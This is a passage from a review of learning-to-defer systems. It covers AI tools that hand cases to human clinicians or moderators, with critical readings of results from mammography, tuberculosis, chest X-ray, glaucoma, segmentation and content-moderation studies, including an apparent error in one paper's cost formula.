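Above the cut-off, the AI would flag the case, so deferring changes the decision only if the clinician clears it. Clearing a healthy patient counts in favour of deferring, and clearing a diseased patient counts against it. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage of deferring is positive.

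Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that a narrow range of scores just below the cut-off contains 2% of all cancers and 1% of all healthy women. If clinicians flag 60% of those cancers and 10% of those healthy women, deferring the range raises sensitivity by 1.2 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.1, so CoDoC defers those cases to clinicians. Another range, with very low scores, contains 0.1% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy women. If clinicians flag half of those cancers and 3% of those healthy women, deferring the range would raise sensitivity by 0.05 points and lower specificity by 0.6, so the AI decides those cases. Typically, the AI decides the cases with the lowest and highest scores, and clinicians decide those in a band in the middle.

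Leibig and colleagues had also looked for such a band, by trying different thresholds and keeping those that worked best on past cases. With little data, many thresholds tie for best. Few past patients have any particular score, and very few of those have cancer, so a threshold can often move between two patients' scores without changing any result. The search gives no reason to prefer one position in that gap over another, but the choice will matter for future patients whose scores fall there.

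CoDoC instead replaces each past case with a small hump spread over the neighbouring scores and adds up the humps, a technique called kernel density estimation. The advantage then becomes a smooth curve, and the points where it crosses zero are the thresholds. The developers tried different amounts of smoothing and kept the amount that worked best on cases set aside for the purpose. With plenty of data, smoothing and threshold search gave nearly identical results, but smoothing did better on a New York dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

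### CoDoC on British and American mammograms

The British test set covered 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed breast cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. Because this count includes cancers that were found years after a clear result, the sensitivities are much lower than in the German data.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
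| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for few false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader only, set for few false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |

The best-known result comes from the fourth row. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe it as 25% fewer false positives than standard practice, without missing any true positives, while the number of readings fell by two thirds, from 2.1 per woman to 0.7. The specificities in the 2022 preprint imply a somewhat smaller gain. Raising specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% lowers the share of healthy women with a false alarm from 3.9% to 3.1%, a reduction of about a fifth, or some 200 women in this test set. At the setting that finds more cancers, CoDoC flagged about 14 more of the 414 cancers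 than double reading did, but it also raised roughly 250 more false alarms.

When CoDoC deferred to a single reader, it needed 0.15 readings per woman. This version raised fewer false alarms than double reading, but its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, which amounts to about 13 more missed cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as more accurate than double reading. They counted a result as "non-inferior" if statistical tests could rule out a loss of more than five percentage points, and a screening programme might well want a stricter limit.

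The population at a community screening centre in the United States was not represented in the AI's training data. The AI did worse there than the local radiologists, who could also consult three-dimensional images. After retuning on local cases, CoDoC kept the radiologists' sensitivity of 50.0%, raised specificity from 88.0% to 91.2%, and removed 55% of the readings. It improved on both the AI and the radiologists after retuning on as few as 40 local cases.

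CoDoC was tested on the New York data with another developer's AI. It matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% with about half the readings. But the test set had only about 30 cancers, and finding 29 out of 30 gives a sensitivity of 96.7%. One more miss would have lowered sensitivity by more than three points, so the gain in specificity is much better established than the claim that sensitivity did not fall.

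A deferral rule that relies on clinicians' past accuracy might fail when the staff change. In the British data, though, CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose decisions it had not learned from, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 points in specificity. It also deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI had markedly lower specificity than the readers, even though it had no access to patients' ages. For that group, combining the AI with the reader made up much of the AI's shortfall in specificity but did not beat the reader alone.

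### Two tuberculosis tools that deferral could not improve

The third setting was tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where a chest X-ray helps decide who should have a genetic test of their sputum. The data covered 23,954 people, all of whom had both the X-ray and the sputum test. Five commercial AI tools had scored the X-rays, and each was more accurate overall than the radiologists.

Deferring to these less accurate readers still improved three of the tools. Specificity rose by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points, with a radiologist reading one in every three or four X-rays. CoDoC can work with readers who are worse than the tool on average, as long as they are better within a certain range of scores.

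Deferral did not significantly improve results for the two most accurate tools. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues let the rule defer in up to ten ranges of scores and tuned it on the test cases themselves, using the correct answers. Even this rule barely improved on the AI alone, so no rule based only on the AI's score could have helped much. A rule that also used the image or facts about the patient might have done better, since it could distinguish between two patients with the same score. A hospital could run the same check on its own past cases before adopting a deferral system.

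Similar systems have followed for other kinds of scan. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes one for staging liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI at early fibrosis, and combining them cut the number of cases that needed a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%. Another summary of the CoDoC work, *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* (2023), reports 11% fewer false positives and 93% less work for clinicians on lung cancer scans. Workload savings vary with how often clinicians outperform the particular AI and how the developers weigh false positives against false negatives.

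### Deferring with the AI's answer attached

When CoDoC defers a case to a clinician, the clinician reads it without the AI's opinion. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, added a third option: showing the clinician the AI's answer along with the case. The answer helps with some cases and not with others, so a routing rule might learn when to show it.

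To test this, the researchers needed readings of the same images with and without AI help. They found only one suitable public dataset, Collab-CXR, which contains 324 chest X-rays and came from an experiment on how radiologists work with AI. They used the 14 findings for which the AI had also given an answer, and treated each combination of image and finding as a separate case. They repeated the test on two larger sets of X-rays.

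| Accuracy | Collab-CXR | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Radiologist alone | 91.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Radiologist with AI advice | 92.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary deferral | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Deferral with the option of advice | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, ordinary deferral was no better than the AI alone. With the third option, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and 38.2% of cases went to a radiologist.

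This result is hard to interpret because the best routing rule, a small neural network, reached 97.5% accuracy even when its only input was the name of the finding. Adding the AI's answer made no difference, and adding general image features lowered accuracy to 94.4% or less. The rule was therefore in effect a fixed list that assigned each finding to the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with advice. Such a list could be useful, but it cannot pick out difficult images, which deferral is usually meant to do.

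A list should also have worked for ordinary deferral. The AI and the unaided radiologist were almost equally accurate on average, but the AI was clearly better on fluid around the lungs, enlarged hearts and fractures, so the radiologist must have been better on some other findings. Choosing the better of the two for each finding should have beaten both. Sun and colleagues suspect that ordinary deferral failed because the rule overfitted, learning accidental patterns in a small dataset. If they are right, guidance accounts for only part of the 5.5-point difference between 92.0% and 97.5%, and the rest comes from comparing it with a badly trained rule.

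The radiologist in this test was also a composite. Up to ten radiologists had read the X-rays in varying combinations, which left too few readings to learn each person's strengths. The researchers therefore pooled the readings into one answer per case. Pooling hides the differences between radiologists, but in practice a hospital sends a case to one radiologist.

The two larger datasets include real readings, but none made with AI help. Sun and colleagues simulated the AI's answers and the advised radiologist's answers by flipping correct labels at a set error rate for each finding. They chose these rates so that the advised radiologist's accuracy fell between the AI's and the unaided radiologist's on nearly every finding. The advised radiologist was therefore rarely the most accurate of the three and should seldom be worth choosing, so it is unclear why this third option added 3.8 points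 on CheXpert. These results provide little evidence about whether real advice would help.

The study offers some evidence on training methods. Training with a loss designed for learning to defer, of a kind with proven guarantees, reached at most 94.4% on Collab-CXR. The small network that did best was trained on the more ordinary task of predicting whether each party would be right. With only 324 images, ease of training may matter more than guarantees that assume unlimited data.

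### When the images change

A rule tuned on past scores works only as long as the scores keep their meaning. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* reports that a software upgrade to mammography equipment tripled the recall rate of a commercial screening AI. Adjusting the AI's threshold brought the rate down from 47.7% to 13.0%. An add-on like CoDoC would have the same problem with each of its thresholds until someone noticed the change and retuned them.

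In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested whether deferral rules based on the AI's uncertainty withstand data shift better than learned deferral rules. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Most of their five uncertainty methods run an image through several versions of a network and defer it if the predictions vary too much.

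They compared these with two learned methods. One used a loss by Mao, Mohri and Zhong. The other, from *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022), feeds the disagreement among several networks into a learned rule. In its original test, on chest X-rays with fluid around the lungs, it deferred 36% of patients and matched the results of a rule without that information, which deferred 69%.

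Wundram and Baumgartner measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on the images that the AI kept. If a method defers the right images, this figure should rise as it defers more. It did for three of the uncertainty methods. For the two learned methods, it rose at first, then began to fall at a deferral rate of about 15% for one and 40% for the other. Small changes in the penalty for deferring also caused large jumps in how many images the learned methods deferred, which would make them difficult to use in a clinic.

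The researchers then added blur or noise to the test images. Blur made little difference, but with moderate noise only two of the uncertainty methods still worked as intended. One of these, SWAG, which samples several versions of a network from its training history, performed best overall. In a more realistic test, using photographs from a camera not represented in the training data, none of the models could recognise glaucoma acceptably, so the researchers did not compare deferral on those images.

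The comparison is less fair to learned deferral than it may seem. It used a fixed penalty for deferring instead of human decisions, so the learned methods could not discover where a doctor does better than the AI. Measuring sensitivity only on the images the AI keeps can also penalise sensible behaviour. Wundram and Baumgartner criticise the method of Liu, Gallego and Barbieri for mostly deferring images with glaucoma. But if a system sends 90 of 100 glaucoma patients to a doctor and wrongly clears the other ten, its sensitivity on the images it kept is zero, even though the people running a screening programme might be pleased with that result. The study is better evidence that learned rules are hard to control than that they send the wrong patients to doctors.

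The same confidence score can also mean something different when the mix of patients changes, even if the AI and the scanner stay the same. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested eight vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary text. The models judged whether each of 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and stated how confident they were in each answer. Of these slices, 1,206 came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the rest from healthy volunteers.

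On the patients' slices, no confidence threshold brought the error rate among any model's kept answers down to 5%, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. At an allowed error rate of 10%, one model could keep its answers on 24.4% of the slices, and the others on at most 2.5%.

For the four models with detailed figures, confidence depended mainly on which answer the model gave and much less on whether the answer was right. One of them, Gemma-4-12B, had an average confidence of 97% when it reported a tumour, whether or not there was one, and about 90% when it reported none. Every tumour reported in a healthy volunteer is an error, so the model was most confident in its wrong answers for that group. Among the patients, 70% of whose slices were abnormal, high confidence was instead a sign of a correct answer. A hospital that tested such a model on one group could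 therefore set a rule that, when used on the other, defers the answers more likely to be right and keeps those more likely to be wrong. The two models that met an error target on the healthy volunteers without deferring anything were among those that missed the most tumours in patients.

These models were general-purpose or lightly adapted, and none was good at the task. The result is a reason for caution about the confidence a chatbot states in words, but it does not imply that the scores of specialised detectors, such as those in the mammography replays, are equally uninformative.

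### Deferring part of an image, or one finding among several

The systems described so far hand over a whole image or question, but a doctor may need to judge only part of it. Segmentation software outlines an organ or tumour by labelling every pixel as inside or outside, and most of its mistakes lie along blurred edges. *DeferredSeg* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that decides for each pixel whether to defer to an expert. An extra term in the training loss encourages it to send neighbouring pixels to the same place, so that an expert receives coherent patches instead of scattered pixels.

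The results depend heavily on whether the expert is simulated or real. Tian and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the area two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. With a simulated expert, the score for liver tumours rose from 59.2% to 91.0%, although DeferredSeg deferred only 0.48% of the pixels. With outlines that real clinicians had drawn earlier, DeferredSeg scored 0.4 to 6.2 points higher than the same model without deferral across five tasks. In two of the five, another fully automatic model scored slightly higher than DeferredSeg with one expert.

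Even the gains with real clinicians may be overstated. In three of the five tasks, the reference outline was a consensus that included the same clinicians who served as experts, so they were partly scored against their own outlines. The share of deferred pixels is also a poor measure of work, because a small tumour occupies few pixels but a radiologist who corrects its edge has to study the tissue around it. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured whether the method saves time.

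When an AI decides separately whether to defer on each of several related findings, its decisions can contradict one another. In a chest X-ray report, pneumonia might be listed under the broader heading of lung opacity. If the AI reports pneumonia but defers on whether there is any opacity, a radiologist has to decide something that the AI's answer has already settled. Strong, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Learning to Defer for Medical Imaging*, show that this can happen even when the rule for each finding is the best possible on its own.

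In tests that included real readers' decisions, deciding each finding separately produced contradictions often enough to matter. One proposed remedy takes the AI's scores and selects the best combination of answers and deferrals that contains no contradictions. The other trains a single model on all the findings together, with their hierarchy built in, and brings contradictions close to zero.

### What past decisions cannot show

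A deferral system changes the mix of cases that clinicians read. Leibig and colleagues point out that the exams their system referred had about the same rate of cancer as screening as a whole, because it removed both clear cancers and clearly normal exams, so radiologists would not need to get used to a much higher rate of disease. But they would lose most of the easy exams, and archived decisions cannot show how that would affect them.

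In the simulations by Mou and colleagues, a person's accuracy depends only on time. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) instead make a person's fatigue increase only with each deferred case, so the routing rule affects how accurate people are. In one example, the person's accuracy starts at 80%, rises to 95% during a warm-up and then falls towards 50%. Their system learns to consider how many cases it has already deferred, and they report that it is more accurate than earlier methods at the same level of human work. However, the fatigue curves come from general psychology and, like those of Mou and colleagues, do not account for how difficult an image is.

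Archived decisions also come from clinicians who had no AI. In a live system, radiologists would know that a case had reached them because the AI could not settle it, and might search longer or recall more patients. Some replays, such as *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues, 2024), try to allow for such reactions, but they have to assume how people will respond. The opinions in an archive may not be independent either. In the British data, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, so the records do not show what the second reader would have decided alone.

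Finally, a replay cannot show what would have followed from a decision that nobody made at the time. If the AI flags a woman whom the radiologists cleared, and she is diagnosed with cancer two years later, the British data count this as a cancer found. Had she been flagged at the time, she would have gone for further tests, which might have shown nothing because the tumour was too small or had not yet formed. Some of the 14 additional cancers that CoDoC flagged may not have been detectable at the time.

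## Deferral tests on datasets of harmful content

Researchers test deferral on harmful content much as they do on medical images, by replaying old cases with known labels. The screening archives also record what individual radiologists decided, but the main moderation studies had only one final label for each item. Those studies used that label as both the correct answer and the reviewer's answer, which in effect assumes that human reviewers are always right.

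### Choosing which comments people read

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied how a platform should use moderators who can read only a fixed share of its comments. They trained classifiers, smaller than today's LLMs, on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to estimate the probability that a comment is toxic. They tested the classifiers on other Wikipedia comments and on about a million comments from some 50 news sites, because a classifier in use must handle topics and slang that were missing from its training data. About 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments and 2.5% of the news comments were toxic.

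The researchers defined a measure of how accurate the classifier and the moderators are together:

joint accuracy = classifier's accuracy + share of comments reviewed × review efficiency

Review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have got wrong. One classifier was 92.3% accurate on the Wikipedia comments. If moderators read 10% of the comments, and the classifier was wrong on 30% of those, joint accuracy would be 92.3% + 3% = 95.3%.

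The formula holds only if moderators are always right. If they were right on 85% of the comments they read and the classifier was right on 70% of the same comments, the gain would be 10% of the 15-point difference, or 1.5 points instead of 3. Kivlichan and colleagues call perfect review a simplifying assumption. It probably overstates the benefit of deferral, because people often disagree about the same comments that a classifier cannot label confidently.

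A common approach is to send moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores, but if a comment has a 98% chance of being toxic, a moderator will nearly always just confirm the classifier's verdict. The alternative is to send the comments whose probability of being toxic is closest to 50%, where the classifier is least certain. The researchers compared the two approaches at review budgets from 0.1% to 20% of all comments. They relied mainly on a joint version of the AUROC, because accuracy is a poor measure when toxic comments are rare.

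Reviewing the least certain comments consistently raised the joint AUROC, by about 0.01, and raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the review order helped more than any change to the classifier.

With a large enough budget, however, reviewing the most toxic-looking comments caught more errors per comment read. The classifiers were more prone to false alarms than to misses, so moderators who worked down the flagged comments eventually found many that were harmless. A smaller budget was enough on the news comments, where toxicity was rarer. Reviewing the least certain comments still gave a higher joint AUROC, but a platform may have other reasons to review the toxic-looking ones, such as a rule that a person must approve every removal. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that such platforms review a mixture of both kinds.

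### Predicting when an LLM moderator is wrong

An LLM can apply a written policy to a post or video, but its stated confidence is often a poor predictor of whether it is right. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict when the LLM's answer is correct. Most of the team works at Zefr, a company that checks whether online content is suitable for advertisers.

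The LLM reads an item together with a definition of the forbidden content and must answer with a single digit:

- 0 means "no".
- 1 means "yes".
- 2 means "inconclusive evidence". Something is missing or unclear, such as a transcript or a video frame.
- 3 means "inconclusive definition". The policy does not settle the case, for example because its definitions conflict between regions.

Restricting the answer to one digit makes it easy to read off the probability the LLM gave each option. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate measures of uncertainty, including the highest probability, the difference between the two highest, and the entropy, which is larger when the probability is spread over more options. They added the LLM's stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and whether it had answered 2 or 3. They tried asking the LLM to reason step by step before answering, but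 left this out because it made the LLM more confident without making its confidence more accurate.

The second model is a ridge regression, a weighted sum of these features with the weights kept small so that overlapping features do not distort the result. It gives the probability that the LLM is right, and the system sends the item to a person if that probability is below a threshold. When the LLM had answered 2 or 3, the researchers asked it again and allowed only yes or no, so they could check the answer against the label.

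The two inconclusive answers are also meant to determine who gets the case. Items with unclear evidence go to senior reviewers. Items that expose a gap in the policy go to the people who write the rules, or become training examples for the model. If the rule-writers close a gap, reviewers don't have to keep settling the same question. The experiments measured whether the system escalated the right items, but not whether the LLM gave the right reason or whether sending cases to different people helped.

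*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) offers some evidence that the reason for an LLM's uncertainty matters when choosing which items experts should label. The LLM may be uncertain because experts disagree about an item, which more labels will not settle, or because it lacks information that labels could supply. Lail estimated the two kinds of uncertainty separately on data about whether one sentence follows from another. For the same number of expert labels, choosing items by the second kind removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. However, choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked equally well and was much simpler.

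Bachar and colleagues tested their system on two datasets. One has 1,680 English texts that OpenAI published with labels for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, with categories such as drugs and military conflict. The researchers fixed the number of LLM errors at 135 out of about 900 decisions in the text test set and 45 out of about 300 in the video test set. The table compares the second model's AUROC with that of the best of three simpler measures: highest probability, difference between the top two, and entropy. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen error.

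| LLM | Texts: best simple measure | Texts: second model | Videos: best simple measure | Videos: second model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.857 | 0.898 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
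| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.828 | 0.863 | 0.625 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 0.748 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | – | – | 0.708 | 0.707 |

On the texts, the second model did better than the simpler measures for all seven LLMs, though only barely for GPT-4o. On the videos, it did better for three LLMs and slightly or clearly worse for six. The researchers write that it "consistently exceeds" the simpler measures, but this is true only of the texts. The second model was trained on only about 800 videos, and the test set contained just 45 errors, so most of the differences on videos could be due to chance.

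A second model also needs training items with known answers. Once a system is in use, the platform learns the correct answer only for items it escalates, and only after a reviewer has judged them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies how a system can learn when to defer under these conditions, when reviewers are busy and items wait in a queue. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) instead finds doubtful cases by having a system judge the same post in plain English and in a version that mixes languages, and sends the post to a reviewer if the two verdicts differ.

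### A cost formula that counts avoided errors twice

Bachar and colleagues also report large savings. With GPT-4o mini on the texts, they put the cost of their system at $38, against $132 for the best simple measure and $127 for trusting every answer. These figures depend on a formula that appears to contain a mistake. If an undetected error costs E and a review costs R, the formula is

cost = E × errors missed + (R − E) × errors escalated + R × correct answers escalated

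The researchers calculated R from reviewers' time and pay, and E from the customers Zefr might lose because of an error, so E does not measure harm to the people who see the content. They set R at about 0.64 times E.

The first term penalizes only errors that the system doesn't escalate, so escalating an error already avoids that penalty. The second term subtracts E again, counting the same benefit twice. If the reviewer is always right, an escalated error should add only R to the total, like any other escalated answer.

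The double counting makes review look worthwhile far too often. Suppose the second model is calibrated and gives the LLM a 60% chance of being right. Trusting the answer has an expected cost of 0.40E and a review costs 0.64E, so the system should trust the answer. But the printed formula subtracts 0.40E from the cost of the review, so the review appears to cost only 0.24E.

If the LLM is right with probability s, the system should escalate under the general cost rule when 1 − s > 0.64, or s < 0.36. Under the printed formula, it escalates when 2 × (1 − s) > 0.64, or s < 0.68. Bachar and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70 and report that the best one was always close to 0.5, which matches neither value. The mismatch could come from poorly calibrated scores or from a difference between the printed formula and the one in their software.

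The reported dollar amounts cannot be ordinary totals either. If 135 errors cost $127, one error costs about $0.94 and one review about $0.60. The system escalated 148 answers from GPT-4o mini, and reviewing them would alone cost $89, more than twice the reported total of $38. The printed formula gives $38 if about 95 of the 148 answers were errors. In that case the system missed 40 errors, which cost another $38, and the true total is about $127, the same as with no review at all. The paper's accuracy figures suggest that the system caught slightly more errors, about 100, which would lower the total to about $122.

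The saving disappears when a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, because reviews then pay for themselves only if at least 64% of the reviewed answers are wrong. That is a very high review efficiency, and 95 out of 148 is about 64%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system escalated 238 answers, and reviewing them would cost about $143 even if the reviews caught every error.

The second model could still be valuable where errors cost more relative to reviews. If a review cost a tenth as much as an error, the same 148 reviews would cut the total cost by about 60%. The extended version of the paper recalculates costs for several ratios of review cost to error cost, but its results are also inconsistent. With the threshold fixed, the total can only rise as this ratio increases, yet Bachar and colleagues report relative costs of 78, 38 and 178 for GPT-4o mini on the texts at ratios of 0.4, 0.64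 and 0.9. The AUROC figures are better evidence for the method than the savings because they do not depend on the cost formula.

### How well LLM judges match human labels

Very few deferral studies use LLM outputs instead of users' posts, comments and videos. Neither Kivlichan and colleagues nor Bachar and colleagues set out to test chatbot responses. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) comes closer, with a filter that sends only some of an LLM's answers for a second check, by another model rather than a person. The second model read 79 answers and blocked 13, but only seven of those blocks were correct.

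More studies have compared ratings by LLM judges (LLMs asked to rate text) with human ratings of the same responses. These comparisons can show how often a judge is wrong, but not whether a routing rule could identify its errors.

In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave three small LLMs 984 prompts that tend to provoke harmful answers. Pairs of students ranked the three responses to each prompt by harmfulness, as did GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Two experts also ranked the responses to 85 of the prompts. The researchers compared rankings using an overlap score, where 1 means identical. Even random rankings overlap somewhat, so the scores are most useful when compared with one another.

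| Overlap on 85 prompts | Experts | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 0.66 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The LLMs agreed with one another more than with the experts, with scores between 0.68 and 0.78. They also found less harm than people did. The difference was smallest for one small model's responses, where the students called 61% harmful and Claude called 56% harmful. A system that asked several LLMs and escalated only when they disagreed would miss the errors they share, including harmful responses they all consider acceptable. However, these LLMs date from 2024, and newer models may be closer to human opinion.

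Agreement was much closer in other comparisons. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a judge based on DeepSeek-V3.2 matched one researcher's labels on 98.6% of 624 responses. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a majority vote of LLM judges matched human labels about 94% of the time across several languages. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between a judge and one human annotator on 185 responses. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

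The difference probably comes largely from the task. These judges had to decide whether a response was harmful at all or, in the DeepSeek test, whether it gave material help with a harmful request. Atil and colleagues asked for three responses to be ranked by harmfulness, which is a matter of degree. A judge can do well on clear cases and still be unreliable on borderline ones, which matter most for deferral. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that even two LLM judges could differ substantially over whether a model had complied with a harmful request, although they agreed on when it had needlessly refused a harmless one.

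LLM judges also disagree where it is unclear what the rules should be. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs judge responses about violence and crime, and responses to requests for help such as financial advice. The judges were more consistent on violence. In the second group, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most responses unsafe, unlike the other five, on the ground that an LLM should not give such advice in regulated fields. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was right. The system by Bachar and colleagues would ideally label many of these cases "inconclusive definition" and send them to the rule-writers.

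In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) compared moderation models' judgements with human labels on a broader collection, built mainly from ten published datasets. They used macro-F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each category and averages the results. OpenAI's moderation model scored 0.77, and Llama Guard, a model made for this task, scored 0.74. Their own model, SafePhi, scored 0.89, but they had trained it on the same collection. LLM moderators had particular trouble with implicit hate and gender bias. Most of the items were not chatbot responses, so the scores are weak evidence of how well these models would judge what a chatbot writes.

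### Over-flagging and overconfidence

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) examines both the errors of LLM moderators and their confidence. The benchmark takes about 200 items, half harmful and half harmless, from each of seven existing datasets. Only BeaverTails consists entirely of prompts paired with model responses. Most of the others contain prompts, statements or descriptions of actions.

A model's overall accuracy does not show whether its errors are mainly false alarms on harmless items or misses of harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. In four of 12 tests, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed which error was more common.

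To test deferral, Hu ranked the items by confidence and assumed that people would review the half with the lowest confidence. The last column of the table gives the error rate on the other half, which the AI decides alone, so this rate does not depend on the reviewers' accuracy.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Errors if AI decides all | Errors on the more confident half |
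| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 32.1% | 24.7% |

Deferral helped every model, but a quarter of OLMo's most confident answers were still wrong. And few platforms could afford to have people review half of all posts.

All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 94% and an average accuracy of 74%. Hu corrected much of this with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This reduced the calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, by a factor of 2.8 to 6, without changing any verdict or the order in which a model ranked its answers. Temperature scaling therefore helps a platform that sets its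 threshold from costs, such as the 0.36 in the earlier calculation. It makes no difference to a platform that always sends the least confident 5% of verdicts to reviewers, because the same items would be sent.

Kivlichan and colleagues had likewise found that standard calibration measures poorly predicted how well a classifier worked with moderators. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) gives a more recent example. On one hate-speech dataset, the confidence scores of a model called Laya did reasonably well on a standard calibration measure but were poor at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

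The balanced test items also make these moderators look more useful than they would be on a real platform. If only 1% of items were harmful, about 97% of Gemma's flags would be false alarms. Even if missing a harmful item were ten times as bad as a false alarm, a program that flagged nothing would do less damage than any of the six general-purpose models. These are small, older models, and newer ones seem to do better. When Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items to check the benchmark, their kappas with the benchmark's labels were 0.89 and 0.87. But they had each dataset's labelling policy to follow, so the comparison with the smaller models is not entirely fair.

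Models built specifically for moderation, often called guards, made fewer false alarms than general-purpose models did on average and were better calibrated. But two of the four guards that Hu tested missed many harmful items (34.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 50.2% for ShieldGemma). ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it often passed content that the other datasets count as harmful.

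A guard can also classify well but have unreliable confidence scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found this for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest classifiers in its comparison. Qwen3Guard also made errors with more than 90% confidence substantially more often than the best-calibrated guard. If the AI deferred only when its confidence was below 90%, no reviewer would see these errors.

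## Experiments on how people use AI advice and handle deferred cases

Simulations of deferral assume that people will either make the same decision on a case as they did in the archived data or always be right. Experiments with live participants can test these assumptions, although most have been about AI advice rather than deferral.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help generally did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, the kind that deferral systems handle. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans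 and A.I. are Useful* points out that only three of the experiments split the work between people and AI according to their strengths. The pooled results are therefore much stronger evidence about advice than about deferral, and they predate most current AI systems.

### How radiologists weighed an AI's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; results first released in 2023) reports an experiment with 227 radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past Stanford patients. Their readings became the Collab-CXR dataset, which Sun and colleagues later used to train deferral rules.

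The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 research model that estimates the probability of each finding from the X-ray alone. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw these probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the AI's earlier answers.

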